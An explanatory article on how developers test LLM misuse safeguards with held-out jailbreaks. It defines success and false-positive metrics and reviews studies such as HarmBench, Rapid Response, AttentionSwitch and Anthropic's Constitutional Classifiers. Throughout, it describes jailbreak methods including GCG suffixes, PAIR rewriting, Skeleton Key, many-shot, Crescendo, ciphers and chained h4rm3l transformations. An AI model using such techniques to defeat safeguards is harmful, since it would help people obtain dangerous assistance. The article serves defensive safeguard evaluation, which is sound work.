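# Testing AI safeguards with jailbreak attacks they were not trained on

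## What held-out attacks are meant to show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain some things that would help a person do serious harm, so developers add safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines these as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help its safeguards should block. Developers run jailbreaks against their own safeguards to see how many get through. Held-out attacks are jailbreaks that developers leave out of the data they use to train and tune the safeguard. A safeguard may block an attack because it recognizes harmful requests in general, or because its training data contained hundreds of copies of that attack. Developers can distinguish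 these explanations only by testing with attacks from outside the training data.

One kind of safeguard, refusal training, changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Another, a classifier, is a separate program, often another language model, that reads text and scores how harmful it is. Input classifiers read what the user sends, while output classifiers read the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. When a score passes a chosen threshold, the service blocks the exchange. Many systems use refusal training and both kinds of classifier, and an outside tester often can't tell which of them stopped a request.

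Red teaming means authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. People first red-teamed language models by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early efforts on models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types stayed about as hard to red-team as size increased.

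### Attacks and success rates in symbols

Let $q$ be a harmful question and $T$ a transformation, meaning a rewriting step such as translating the question or placing it inside a story. The attack is then $T(q)$, and an attacker can stack steps, as in $T_2(T_1(q))$. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls $q$ a "seed prompt" and $T(q)$ an "attack prompt". It classifies $q$ by hazard domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattack, and separately classifies $T$ by attack family, a group of attacks that disguise or frame a request in the same way. In principle, any transformation can be applied to a question from any hazard domain.

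Write $M$ for the whole system under test, safeguards included, and $g$ for the grader, which may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. The grader returns 1 if the response gives the harmful help that $q$ asked for and 0 if it does not. For a set of transformations $F$ and a set of questions $Q$, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(F,Q)=\frac{1}{|F|\,|Q|}\sum_{T\in F}\sum_{q\in Q} g\big(q,\,M(T(q))\big).$$

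The grader judges the response against the original $q$ because rewriting a question can lose its meaning. If a cipher garbles a request so badly that the model answers something harmless, the attack has failed, even though the model didn't refuse. Testers often check for this with a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse. If even that model gives nothing harmful in reply to $T(q)$, the attack was weak, and a safeguard's success against it is little evidence that the safeguard works.

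For a set $B$ of harmless requests, the false positive rate is the share that the system wrongly blocks:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[M\text{ blocks }b\big].$$

The generalisation gap compares transformations from outside the training data with transformations like those inside it:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{ASR}(F_{\text{out}},Q)-\mathrm{ASR}(F_{\text{in}},Q).$$

If attacks succeed about as often when held out as when used in training, this suggests that what the safeguard learned carries over to new ways of disguising a harmful request. The safeguard could still be poor, since both success rates could be high.

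Maple and colleagues report a similarly named measure, the Resilience Gap, which compares bare questions with disguised ones. Across eight openly downloadable models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the bare questions to 18.65% under attack. This difference of 7.57 points measures how much the disguises help an attacker. It does not show which disguises each developer had trained against, so it cannot be used to measure the generalisation gap.

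### What a random split hides

Suppose a developer has 20 templates, each a fixed text with a slot for a question, and 100 harmful questions. Putting every question into every template gives 2,000 attack prompts. The developer shuffles them, trains a classifier on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. The classifier catches 396 of the 400, or 99%.

None of those 400 prompts appeared in training, so the test is valid in a narrow sense. But the training data contained about 80 prompts from each template, and every question appeared there in other templates. The classifier could score 99% by memorising the fixed text of the 20 templates and ignoring the questions.

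Now suppose the developer holds out four whole templates, trains on the 1,600 prompts from the other 16, and tests on the 400 from the four. The amounts of training and test data are the same as before, but the classifier now catches 280 of the 400, or 70%. If it would still catch 99% of new questions in the 16 training templates, and the model answers every prompt the classifier misses, the attack success rate is 30% on the held-out templates and 1% on the training templates. The generalisation gap is therefore 29 percentage points.

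Even the 70% needs some care, because 400 prompts from four templates are closer to four observations than to 400. The 280 catches might be 70 from each template, or they might be 93% of the prompts from three templates and none from the fourth. The second case would be much worse, because the fourth template would be a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain, and an attacker needs only one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning systems, recommends counting success example by example, so that an attack counts as successful on an example if any attack in the set works on it. By that count, if each template were caught 70% of the time and misses were independent across templates, at least one of the four would get through for $1-0.7^4$,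 or about 76%, of the questions.

The effect also appears in real data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contained ordinary requests, and others contained jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task). Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With one eight-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual random splits. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

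Fomin's explanation is that the classifiers partly learn where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals whether the prompt is malicious. He trained a classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. His results also show that calling a test set "held-out" guarantees little. Several of the datasets come with official test sets, which are held out in the ordinary sense, and on those the AUC was 0.997.

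A stricter split does not always produce a gap. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. It leaves each of four attack families out of training in turn, then tests the detector on that family. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false positives. This may be because attacks with such a narrow aim look alike across families, so the held-out family differed little from the others.

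Image recognition researchers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and the standard defence, adversarial training, adds altered pictures to the training data. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked how well this training works against alterations the defender did not plan for. They trained 48 models and tested them against eight attacks, including imitations of fog and snow. On their scale, a model scores 100 if it does as well as models trained against the attack being tested.

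One common attack changes every pixel by no more than a set limit. Training against it at a limit of 4 raised the average score on six other attacks from 14.0 to 42.3, so some protection carried over. But raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased the score on the training attack from 82.6 to 89.1 and lowered the average on the other six from 42.2 to 37.5. A developer who watched only the training attack would have mistaken this for progress. Kang and colleagues asked others not to train on their six attacks when using them as a test, and said that the suite gives no exhaustive guarantee.

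### Five things to hold out

The template example holds out only a disguise. Other experiments hold out something else, so a good result in them supports a different conclusion.

The mildest version holds out only the questions, so the safeguard has already been trained on the same jailbreak techniques applied to other requests. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of classifiers that judge safety, took 1,400 test items from two outside benchmarks, kept them all out of training, and used them only after every choice between models was final. The timing matters because a developer who tries ten classifiers and keeps the one with the best test score has in effect tuned on the test set.

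Testing a defence on new questions does not show whether the result depends on the particular attacks used. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that read images as well as text, acknowledges this limit in its own first test. To address it, the researchers held out attacks by date. Four of the study's eleven attacks did not yet exist when the researchers fixed the defence's prompts, so nobody could have picked those four to make the result look better. However, all four hid the request in an image, while five of the seven older attacks used text, so a difference between old and new attacks could have come from the medium. The researchers then compared the new attacks with only the older image attacks, and their main contrast held for eight of ten pairings of guard and target model in both groups.

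How much a held-out group of attacks differs from the training attacks depends on how broadly the group is defined. Maple and colleagues use a classification with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Holding out one mechanism while training on closely related ones is a much easier test than holding out a whole family, but a paper could fairly describe either as testing on unseen attacks.

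Researchers can also hold out a hazard domain, for example by training a safeguard on chemical weapons requests and testing it on cyberattack requests. This makes sense for refusal training, which should cover both. It makes less sense for a classifier built to guard only chemical weapons, because the classifier isn't meant to block cyberattack questions. Protection may also vary by subject. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for certain categories of malicious request, though vulnerabilities remain.

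The phrase "held-out domain-specific jailbreaks" comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). "Domain-specific" means that all the attacks ask about the subject the classifier guards. "Held-out" means that the disguise $T$ is new, although the question $q$ comes from the domain that training covered. Most tests with similar names work the same way. A low success rate in such a test is evidence that the safeguard resists new styles of attack on a familiar subject, but the test doesn't cover other subjects.

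Testers can also hold out the attacker, using people or programs whose earlier attempts were not included in the training data. A new attacker tends to use unfamiliar disguises and phrasings and choose different questions, and testers don't have to decide beforehand what counts as a new family of attacks. But when such an attacker succeeds, it is harder to tell which of these differences was responsible.

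Finally, the setting or target can also be new. A classifier tuned on chat might have to guard an agent that reads web pages and runs code, or an automated attacker trained against one model might face another. The second case tests the attacker, and a high success rate means that it learned something more general than the quirks of the model it trained against.

### Why a catch rate needs a false positive rate beside it

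A classifier that blocks everything catches every attack. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Less drastically, a developer can catch more held-out attacks by lowering the classifier's threshold, without making it any better at telling new attacks from harmless requests. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the classifier from the template example catches 70% of held-out attacks while blocking 0.5% of harmless requests. With a lower threshold and no further training, it might catch 95% while blocking 10%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, wrongful refusals would rise from 5,000 to 100,000.

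Comparing two safeguards, or two versions of one, is meaningful only if both run at the same false positive rate. The alternative is to publish the whole curve of catch rate against false positive rate, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for any defence that can reject inputs. The area under this curve (AUC) is a weaker substitute because it averages over every threshold, including many that no service could use.

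The measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Everyday traffic contains little chemistry, so a chemical-weapons classifier can appear to have almost no false positives there and still block many chemistry students' harmless questions. A harmless question inside a jailbreak template, $T(b)$, is harder to judge. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may make a system resilient by training it to recognise the marks of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. Three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on the bare questions, and they list this kind of refusal among the possible causes. Whether it counts as a fault is debatable, since few people put an innocent question in a jailbreak. But a system that works this way has learned to recognise the templates, so it would probably do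 worse when they change.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A static attack set is a list fixed before the test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the safeguard's behaviour. Whether an attack set is static is separate from whether it is held out. A static list can be entirely new to the safeguard, and most published held-out sets are static.

Static lists of attacks take few resources to run and test every system on the same attacks. But Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreak Foundry* that these lists become outdated as new attacks appear and people retune old ones. Once a list is public, developers can also train on it, which is why Maple and colleagues keep theirs secret.

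What a static list cannot do is put a ceiling on an attacker's success. If $S$ is the list and $\mathcal{T}$ is everything an attacker could try, then

$$\max_{T\in S}\mathrm{ASR}(\{T\},Q)\;\le\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{ASR}(\{T\},Q).$$

Testing a safeguard on a list of known attacks measures how well it resists those attacks, but the developer also wants to know how well it will resist attacks that aren't on the list. Making the list longer helps less than one might hope. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who studies the system and looks for the failure is more likely to find it than someone drawing inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and they ask testers to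 assume an attacker who knows how the defence works.

Later work followed that advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed attacks for each of thirteen published defences for image classifiers, to check whether the original evaluations had been adequate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined language models. According to Fomin's summary, adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

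Few developers can hire enough people to write thousands of attacks, so much of the testing relies on attack generators. There are four main kinds.

- A program can combine transformations: with 20 of them, ordered pairs alone give 380 different two-step disguises for each question.
- A developer can prompt a language model, describing known techniques to it and asking for new attacks in the same spirit.
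- A program can search with feedback, sending a candidate to the target, reading the response, revising the candidate and trying again.
- A developer can train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model itself so that whatever earned a success becomes more likely next time.

The first two can run without feedback from the target. The search is adaptive by design, and so is the trained attacker if its training uses the safeguard under test.

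Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared two of these methods at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Simple prompting produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

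Given that result, a thousand prompts from such an attacker amount to something close to one held-out attack. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that piling up near-identical attacks adds little. A clean result would also be limited, because Perez and colleagues say that if no test question draws harmful behaviour, this is evidence of low risk on the distribution of questions tested. And if a developer trains a safeguard on some of a generator's output and then tests it on more of the same, the test prompts will be new but will use the same trick, as in a random split.

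## Training on some attack families and testing on others

In several experiments since 2024, researchers have trained a safeguard on some attack families and tested it on others. The results depend heavily on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks.

### HarmBench and training against a single attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a public suite for comparing attacks and defences. The models tested in the paper are now old, but researchers still draw test requests from the suite. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, meaning things a model should not do when asked, on subjects ranging from cybercrime to misinformation. Of these, 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. Under the suite's rules, nobody may tune an attack or a defence on the 410 behaviours reserved for testing.

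Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and used an automated grader to judge most of the answers. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. This revised the earlier finding by Ganguli and colleagues that, among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to red-team.

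Mazeika and colleagues then trained a model against one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to change the string piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer by complying. The strings usually look like gibberish. Finding one took about 20 minutes on a seven-billion-parameter model, which was too slow to repeat at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and continued improving them as the model changed.

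At each of 500 steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and then updated the model. For an attack prompt $x$ and the compliant opening $t$ that GCG aims for, two of the training losses were

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x).$$

Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}$ makes the compliant opening less likely, and lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}$ makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third loss trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Every 50 steps, the procedure reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

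GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the GCG-trained model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 chat models, which were among the most robust models then available. Averaged over a larger set of attacks, though, the GCG-trained model came third, behind both Llama 2 models. It must therefore have done worse than they did on the other attacks taken together.

The GCG-trained model resisted every attack, including those it was not trained on, better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks for protection to generalise.

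### Learning an attack from one example

A developer can't collect every attack family in advance. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied an approach in which the developer waits for a new attack to appear in use, gathers a few examples and quickly updates the safeguard. They assumed the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if too late to stop the answer.

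Peng and colleagues' benchmark uses six attack strategies. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to make training examples, on another 100 for an in-distribution test, and on a third set of 100 for an out-of-distribution test. The in-distribution test uses the strategies in the form the defender has seen. For the out-of-distribution test, they altered each strategy to imitate an attacker who adjusts a technique after a developer blocks it.

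| Strategy | Form seen in training | Change in the out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated and misspelled words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
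| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the subject gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The in-distribution test holds out only the harmful requests. The out-of-distribution test also holds out a variant of each disguise, but neither test contains a new attack family. Some of the held-out variants differ from the training attacks much more than others. A many-shot attack with more examples looks much like one with fewer, while a new code makes the whole text look different.

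One example is too little to train a classifier on, so Peng and colleagues generated more. They gave the example to a language model, which summarised how the attack worked and then wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. They then built five defences using the results and ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The strongest defence was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. They used it to protect three models, including GPT-4o, and averaged the results.

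With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned classifier reduced attack success by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and 93.6% on the out-of-distribution test. The paper also gives these reductions as more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold. What remains depends on the starting rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of attacks in both tests succeeded before the update:

$$40\%\times(1-0.996)=0.16\%,\qquad 40\%\times(1-0.936)=2.56\%.$$

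Out of 10,000 attempts of each kind, 16 familiar attacks and 256 altered ones would still succeed. The generalisation gap is only 2.4 percentage points, but an attacker who alters the technique would succeed 16 times as often. The two rates average 1.36%, close to the 1.3% that Peng and colleagues report for the two test sets combined, so the true starting rate may be near 40%.

In another of the five defences, a language model wrote regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to filter out the attacks. With one example per strategy, this also reduced in-distribution attack success more than 15-fold. But it lost far more of its effect on the altered attacks than the fine-tuned classifier did, probably because the patterns matched particular wording. If the test had included only in-distribution attacks, the filter would have looked like a good substitute for the classifier that takes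 less compute.

The fine-tuned classifier missed 12% of attacks across the two test sets when it was trained without generated variants, and 1.3% when it was trained with the full set. The variants were useful training data here, although a large batch of near-copies makes a poor test set.

The evidence on false positives is weaker. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep the original system's refusal rate, and refusals of harmless test requests rose only slightly. But the harmless requests for training and testing both came from WildChat, and automated filters had screened them for inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the small increase may be partly due to fitting the classifier to WildChat. Fomin's classifiers had a similar problem, since they partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

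Rapid response also leaves a period in which the new attack works. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse where each failure does little harm than to cases where one answer could be very damaging. *Rapid Poison* reports that production systems, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (a set of protections for its more capable models), now use rapid response. It also reports that attackers can plant misleading examples in the data a rapid response system learns from.

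### Training without any jailbreaks

In one experiment in *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their defence only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. The defence adjusts the model's attention heads, the components that relate each word to the words before it, without changing the model's weights. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by a factor between one fifth and five. The factor depends on the text and applies only while the model reads the prompt.

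During training, the adjusted model learns to refuse harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones as it did before. The refusals it learns from are based on ones the unadjusted model already gives. Training therefore probably does more to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse than to teach the model to recognise harm. That would help explain how only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples can be enough for each version in this experiment.

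The test covers nine kinds of harmful prompt, with 235 prompts of each. One kind is plain harmful requests, and the others are human-written jailbreaks, PAIR, GCG and five more attacks that search for a string to add to the request. Averaged over five models, the version trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of the prompts, and the main version, which also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG, rejected 96.58%.

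The models already rejected 71.2% of these prompts with no added defence, so training on plain requests reduced the share that succeeded from 28.8% to 3.6%, about eightfold. The nine kinds include the plain requests, which resemble the training data. Without them, the rejection rate after training is 96.1%.

To measure over-refusal, Obidov and colleagues used 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to shoot a goal in football. The plain-trained version refused 10.32% of them, 1.7 percentage points more than the 8.64% refused by the undefended models. On ordinary requests, the share without a helpful answer rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. These figures are needed because training a model to reject harmful prompts can also stop it from helping with ordinary requests. Conventional fine-tuning with the same number of examples rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, almost as many as the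 defence did, but the resulting models gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of ordinary requests.

Some attacks are harder to stop than others even before training, and this can distort the generalisation gap. The undefended models rejected 90.4% of plain requests but only 57.2% of human-written jailbreaks, a difference not caused by holding out data. A fairer comparison keeps the test attack fixed and changes only the training data. Obidov and colleagues' results allow this, because they trained three versions, each on a single kind of harmful prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts rejected, averaged over the five models.

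| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 |
| Plain requests only | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| GCG only | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 |

Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 1.1% of the time against the version trained on them and about 6% of the time against the other two. For GCG, the rate was 1.9% with GCG in the training data and between 2.5% and 4.4% without it. Leaving a jailbreak family out of training weakened the defence against it, but most of the protection remained.

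In HarmBench, training against GCG helped less against PAIR. PAIR also got through the GCG-only version most often, but that version still rejected 92.3% of PAIR prompts, up from 48.9% with no defence. The two experiments use different models and defences, so comparing them doesn't show exactly why this result was better.

Obidov and colleagues also chose the defence's settings with a validation set that contained human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, so neither kind of attack was fully held out, even from the version trained on plain requests. That leaves six attacks that were used in neither training nor tuning. Five of them, like GCG, use the model's internals to search for a string that makes it comply, and one of those five is a direct extension of GCG. Only PAIR works in a clearly different way, so the six attacks are closer to two independent tests than to six.

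The attacks also became more effective when they could respond to the defence. Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against models protected by the plain-trained version. Rejection of GCG fell from 95.6% with fixed prompts to 88.9%, and rejection of PAIR fell from 93.8% to 81.5%, which roughly tripled PAIR's success rate. The fixed prompts gave a fair idea of how the protection carried over to new disguises, but they understated what an attacker could achieve.

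Small differences between these rates deserve little weight. A human annotator checked the automated grader on 180 responses to harmful prompts and disagreed with it on about 4% of them. That is slightly more than the 3.6% of prompts that the grader counted as successful against the plain-trained version.

### What a near-perfect score can mean

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports the highest scores in a test of this design. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training. Each of the four test sets contained about 1,000 attacks, and the detector appears to have missed only one in total. It may have learned what these attacks have in common well enough to recognize new families. Alternatively, the families may have been so alike that leaving one out changed little, or the harmless examples may have been too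 easy to tell from attacks. The paper's other experiments give some evidence on each possibility.

The detector monitors a whole session for attempts to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, forming groups of related queries. A classifier then examines each group using only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the queries.

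Extraction attacks often reword the same request many times, which produces large groups of similar queries. A new family that works this way will resemble attacks the classifier was trained on, whatever its wording. This is real generalisation, because repeated rewording is part of how such attacks work, but it covers only attacks that need many queries. The system uses the classifier only once a group has 30 queries, and according to the paper, very short sessions may escape early detection. A separate detector checks individual prompts, but by itself it caught only 69% of attacks in three tests with ordinary conversations.

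In the same tests, the researchers added a statistical filter that flags groups with unusually high total similarity. The filter is not trained on examples of attacks, but it raised the catch rate from 69% to 100%. The trained classifier then helped mainly by removing false alarms. This suggests that these attacks were easy to detect without training on any attack family. If so, leaving one family out of the classifier's training was not a demanding test.

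The harmless examples may also have been too easy. In the leave-one-family-out test, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, and the detector raised no false alarms. In another experiment, which mixed all four attack families into WildChat conversations, the detector caught 98% of attacks but also flagged 3.4% of harmless queries. With one attack for every nine harmless queries, as in the paper's mixed workloads, about 24% of its alarms would be false. If only one query in a thousand were an attack, about 97% of its alarms would be false at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

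The most useful control would put harmless questions into the held-out disguises. Let $q$ be a harmful question, $b$ a harmless one on the same subject with similar vocabulary, and $T$ a transformation from a family outside the training data. A tester would then run $T(q)$, $T(b)$ and the undisguised $b$ through the safeguard. The three explanations predict different results:

| What the safeguard mainly recognises | Harmful question in disguise, $T(q)$ | Harmless question in disguise, $T(b)$ | Harmless question undisguised, $b$ |
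|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Features that disguises share | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| The subject or alarming words | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The usual attack score covers only $T(q)$, which all three kinds of safeguard block. Suppose a safeguard blocks 98% of harmful questions in a new disguise and 1% of ordinary requests. If it also blocks 95% of harmless questions in that disguise, it is mostly detecting the disguise. If it blocks only 3% of those harmless questions, the evidence that it generalises is much stronger. The alarming questions that Obidov and colleagues used resemble the undisguised $b$, although they were not matched to the attack questions. Neither those questions nor ordinary requests from WildChat show what a safeguard does with $T(b)$.

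The corresponding control for the leakage detector is a user who rewords one harmless request many times, as when editing a letter. The paper names iterative editing as a possible source of false alarms, but its tests on ordinary conversations only partly cover it.

To make the control more informative, testers should hold out closely related attacks together. For AttentionSwitch, that would mean removing GCG and the other string-search attacks from both training and tuning before testing on any of them. Testers should also use a helpful-only model to check that the disguise has not garbled the questions, including the harmless ones.

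## Anthropic's chemical-weapons test of Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic published a test in which it sent thousands of disguised questions about chemical weapons to a model protected by a safeguard. Many of the disguises were of kinds absent from the safeguard's training data. The safeguard, which Sharma and colleagues named Constitutional Classifiers, consists of two language models that monitor the inputs and outputs of a third. They chose separate classifiers partly because, in preliminary experiments, they had fine-tuned a model on attacks that worked against it and the protection did not generalise reliably, for instance from text to code.

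### Training the classifiers

Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to block and what to allow. The harmful categories cover obtaining, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, medicines, household products and everyday tasks such as planning a workout, as well as crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and counterfeiting. The classifiers therefore learn to let phishing requests through, and the guarded model's own refusal training must handle them.

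A helpful-only model turns these rules into training data. It writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers, and another prompted model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then augment the data by adding rewritten copies of each example. They translate the text, paraphrase it, vary the system prompt, apply known jailbreak techniques, and combine these steps. These transformations determine which attacks in the test count as new. The developers also add harmless text from contractors.

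Adding examples written from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had the contractors' harmless text. This is probably because of the false positive limit. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also describe an attack generator, a helpful-only model prompted to write new attacks. The model outlines a conversation in stages and then writes out each stage, producing long, multi-turn attacks. Successful attacks go into a pool of examples for the next round. Many early successes did not elicit an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The developers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question asked directly.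 They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects, and together they made up less than 2% of the training data.

The classifiers in the chemical-weapons test did not use this generator's data, although those in an earlier prototype did. The generator's harmless questions were too close to the harmful categories and added noise. Anything the test classifiers learned about disguises therefore came from the augmented examples.

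The input classifier predicted whether a fixed sentence should end by calling the conversation harmful. The output classifier received the answer without the prompt and scored it again after each token (a word or part of a word). Both started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with no training in helpfulness or refusal. Starting from the finished chat model gave worse results, probably because that model already applied a broader definition of harm. The classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

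Scoring an unfinished answer requires a special training objective. Let $t_{1:T}$ be a complete answer of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The output classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model. The second term penalises a wrong prediction of the label $y$ at every position. Since $y$ describes the whole answer, even the opening words of a harmful answer are labelled "harmful", so the classifier learns to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful.

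In use, the service can't take back a decision to stop an answer if later scores fall, so the highest score so far is the one that counts. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because each example then teaches the classifier about only one position. The developers blend the two kinds of score instead:

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=(1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(z(t_{1:T'})\big)+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big).$$

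Here $z$ is the classifier's raw score and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### Combining transformations into attacks

The test uses ten predetermined questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues disguised them following a method from *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), in which each attack is a short program that chains several transformations.

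The original h4rm3l system also searches for effective attacks. In each round, it shows a language model 15 example programs and asks for 20 new ones. It tries each new program on five harmful requests and adds it to the pool of examples if it scores above the pool's average. The search produced 15,891 attacks against six models, all now superseded. Of these attacks, 2,656 had an estimated success rate of 40% or more. Programs with more steps generally succeeded more often. An attack that worked well on one model often worked poorly on others, so a list of attacks tuned to one system can make a different system look safer than it is.

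Five requests are too few to measure a success rate. An attack that works half the time will succeed on all five about 3% of the time, so a search through thousands of attacks will find many that score 100% by luck. Doumbouya and colleagues retested the best attacks from their search on 50 requests. Against Claude 3 Sonnet, some had scored 100% in the search, but none exceeded 44% in the retest. Luck explains only part of that drop, because Anthropic had meanwhile noticed the harmful traffic and put extra filters on the researchers' account.

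Sharma and colleagues adopted the idea of chaining steps. They drew the steps from published jailbreaks, internal red teaming of earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewording by a language model. They do not describe searching for attacks against the guarded system, so the attack set is static, though it includes some attacks designed to get past classifiers.

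They then removed prompts that no longer worked as attacks. They dropped a disguised question if a helpful-only model gave no harmful answer to it, or if the answer overlapped too little with the answer to the plain question, which suggested that the disguise had changed the question's meaning. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls a model used in this way a positive control. This filtering ensures that nearly every prompt in the set has worked at least once on an unprotected model. It also makes the set harder to defend against than an unfiltered one, so its success rates do not estimate how often a casual attacker would succeed.

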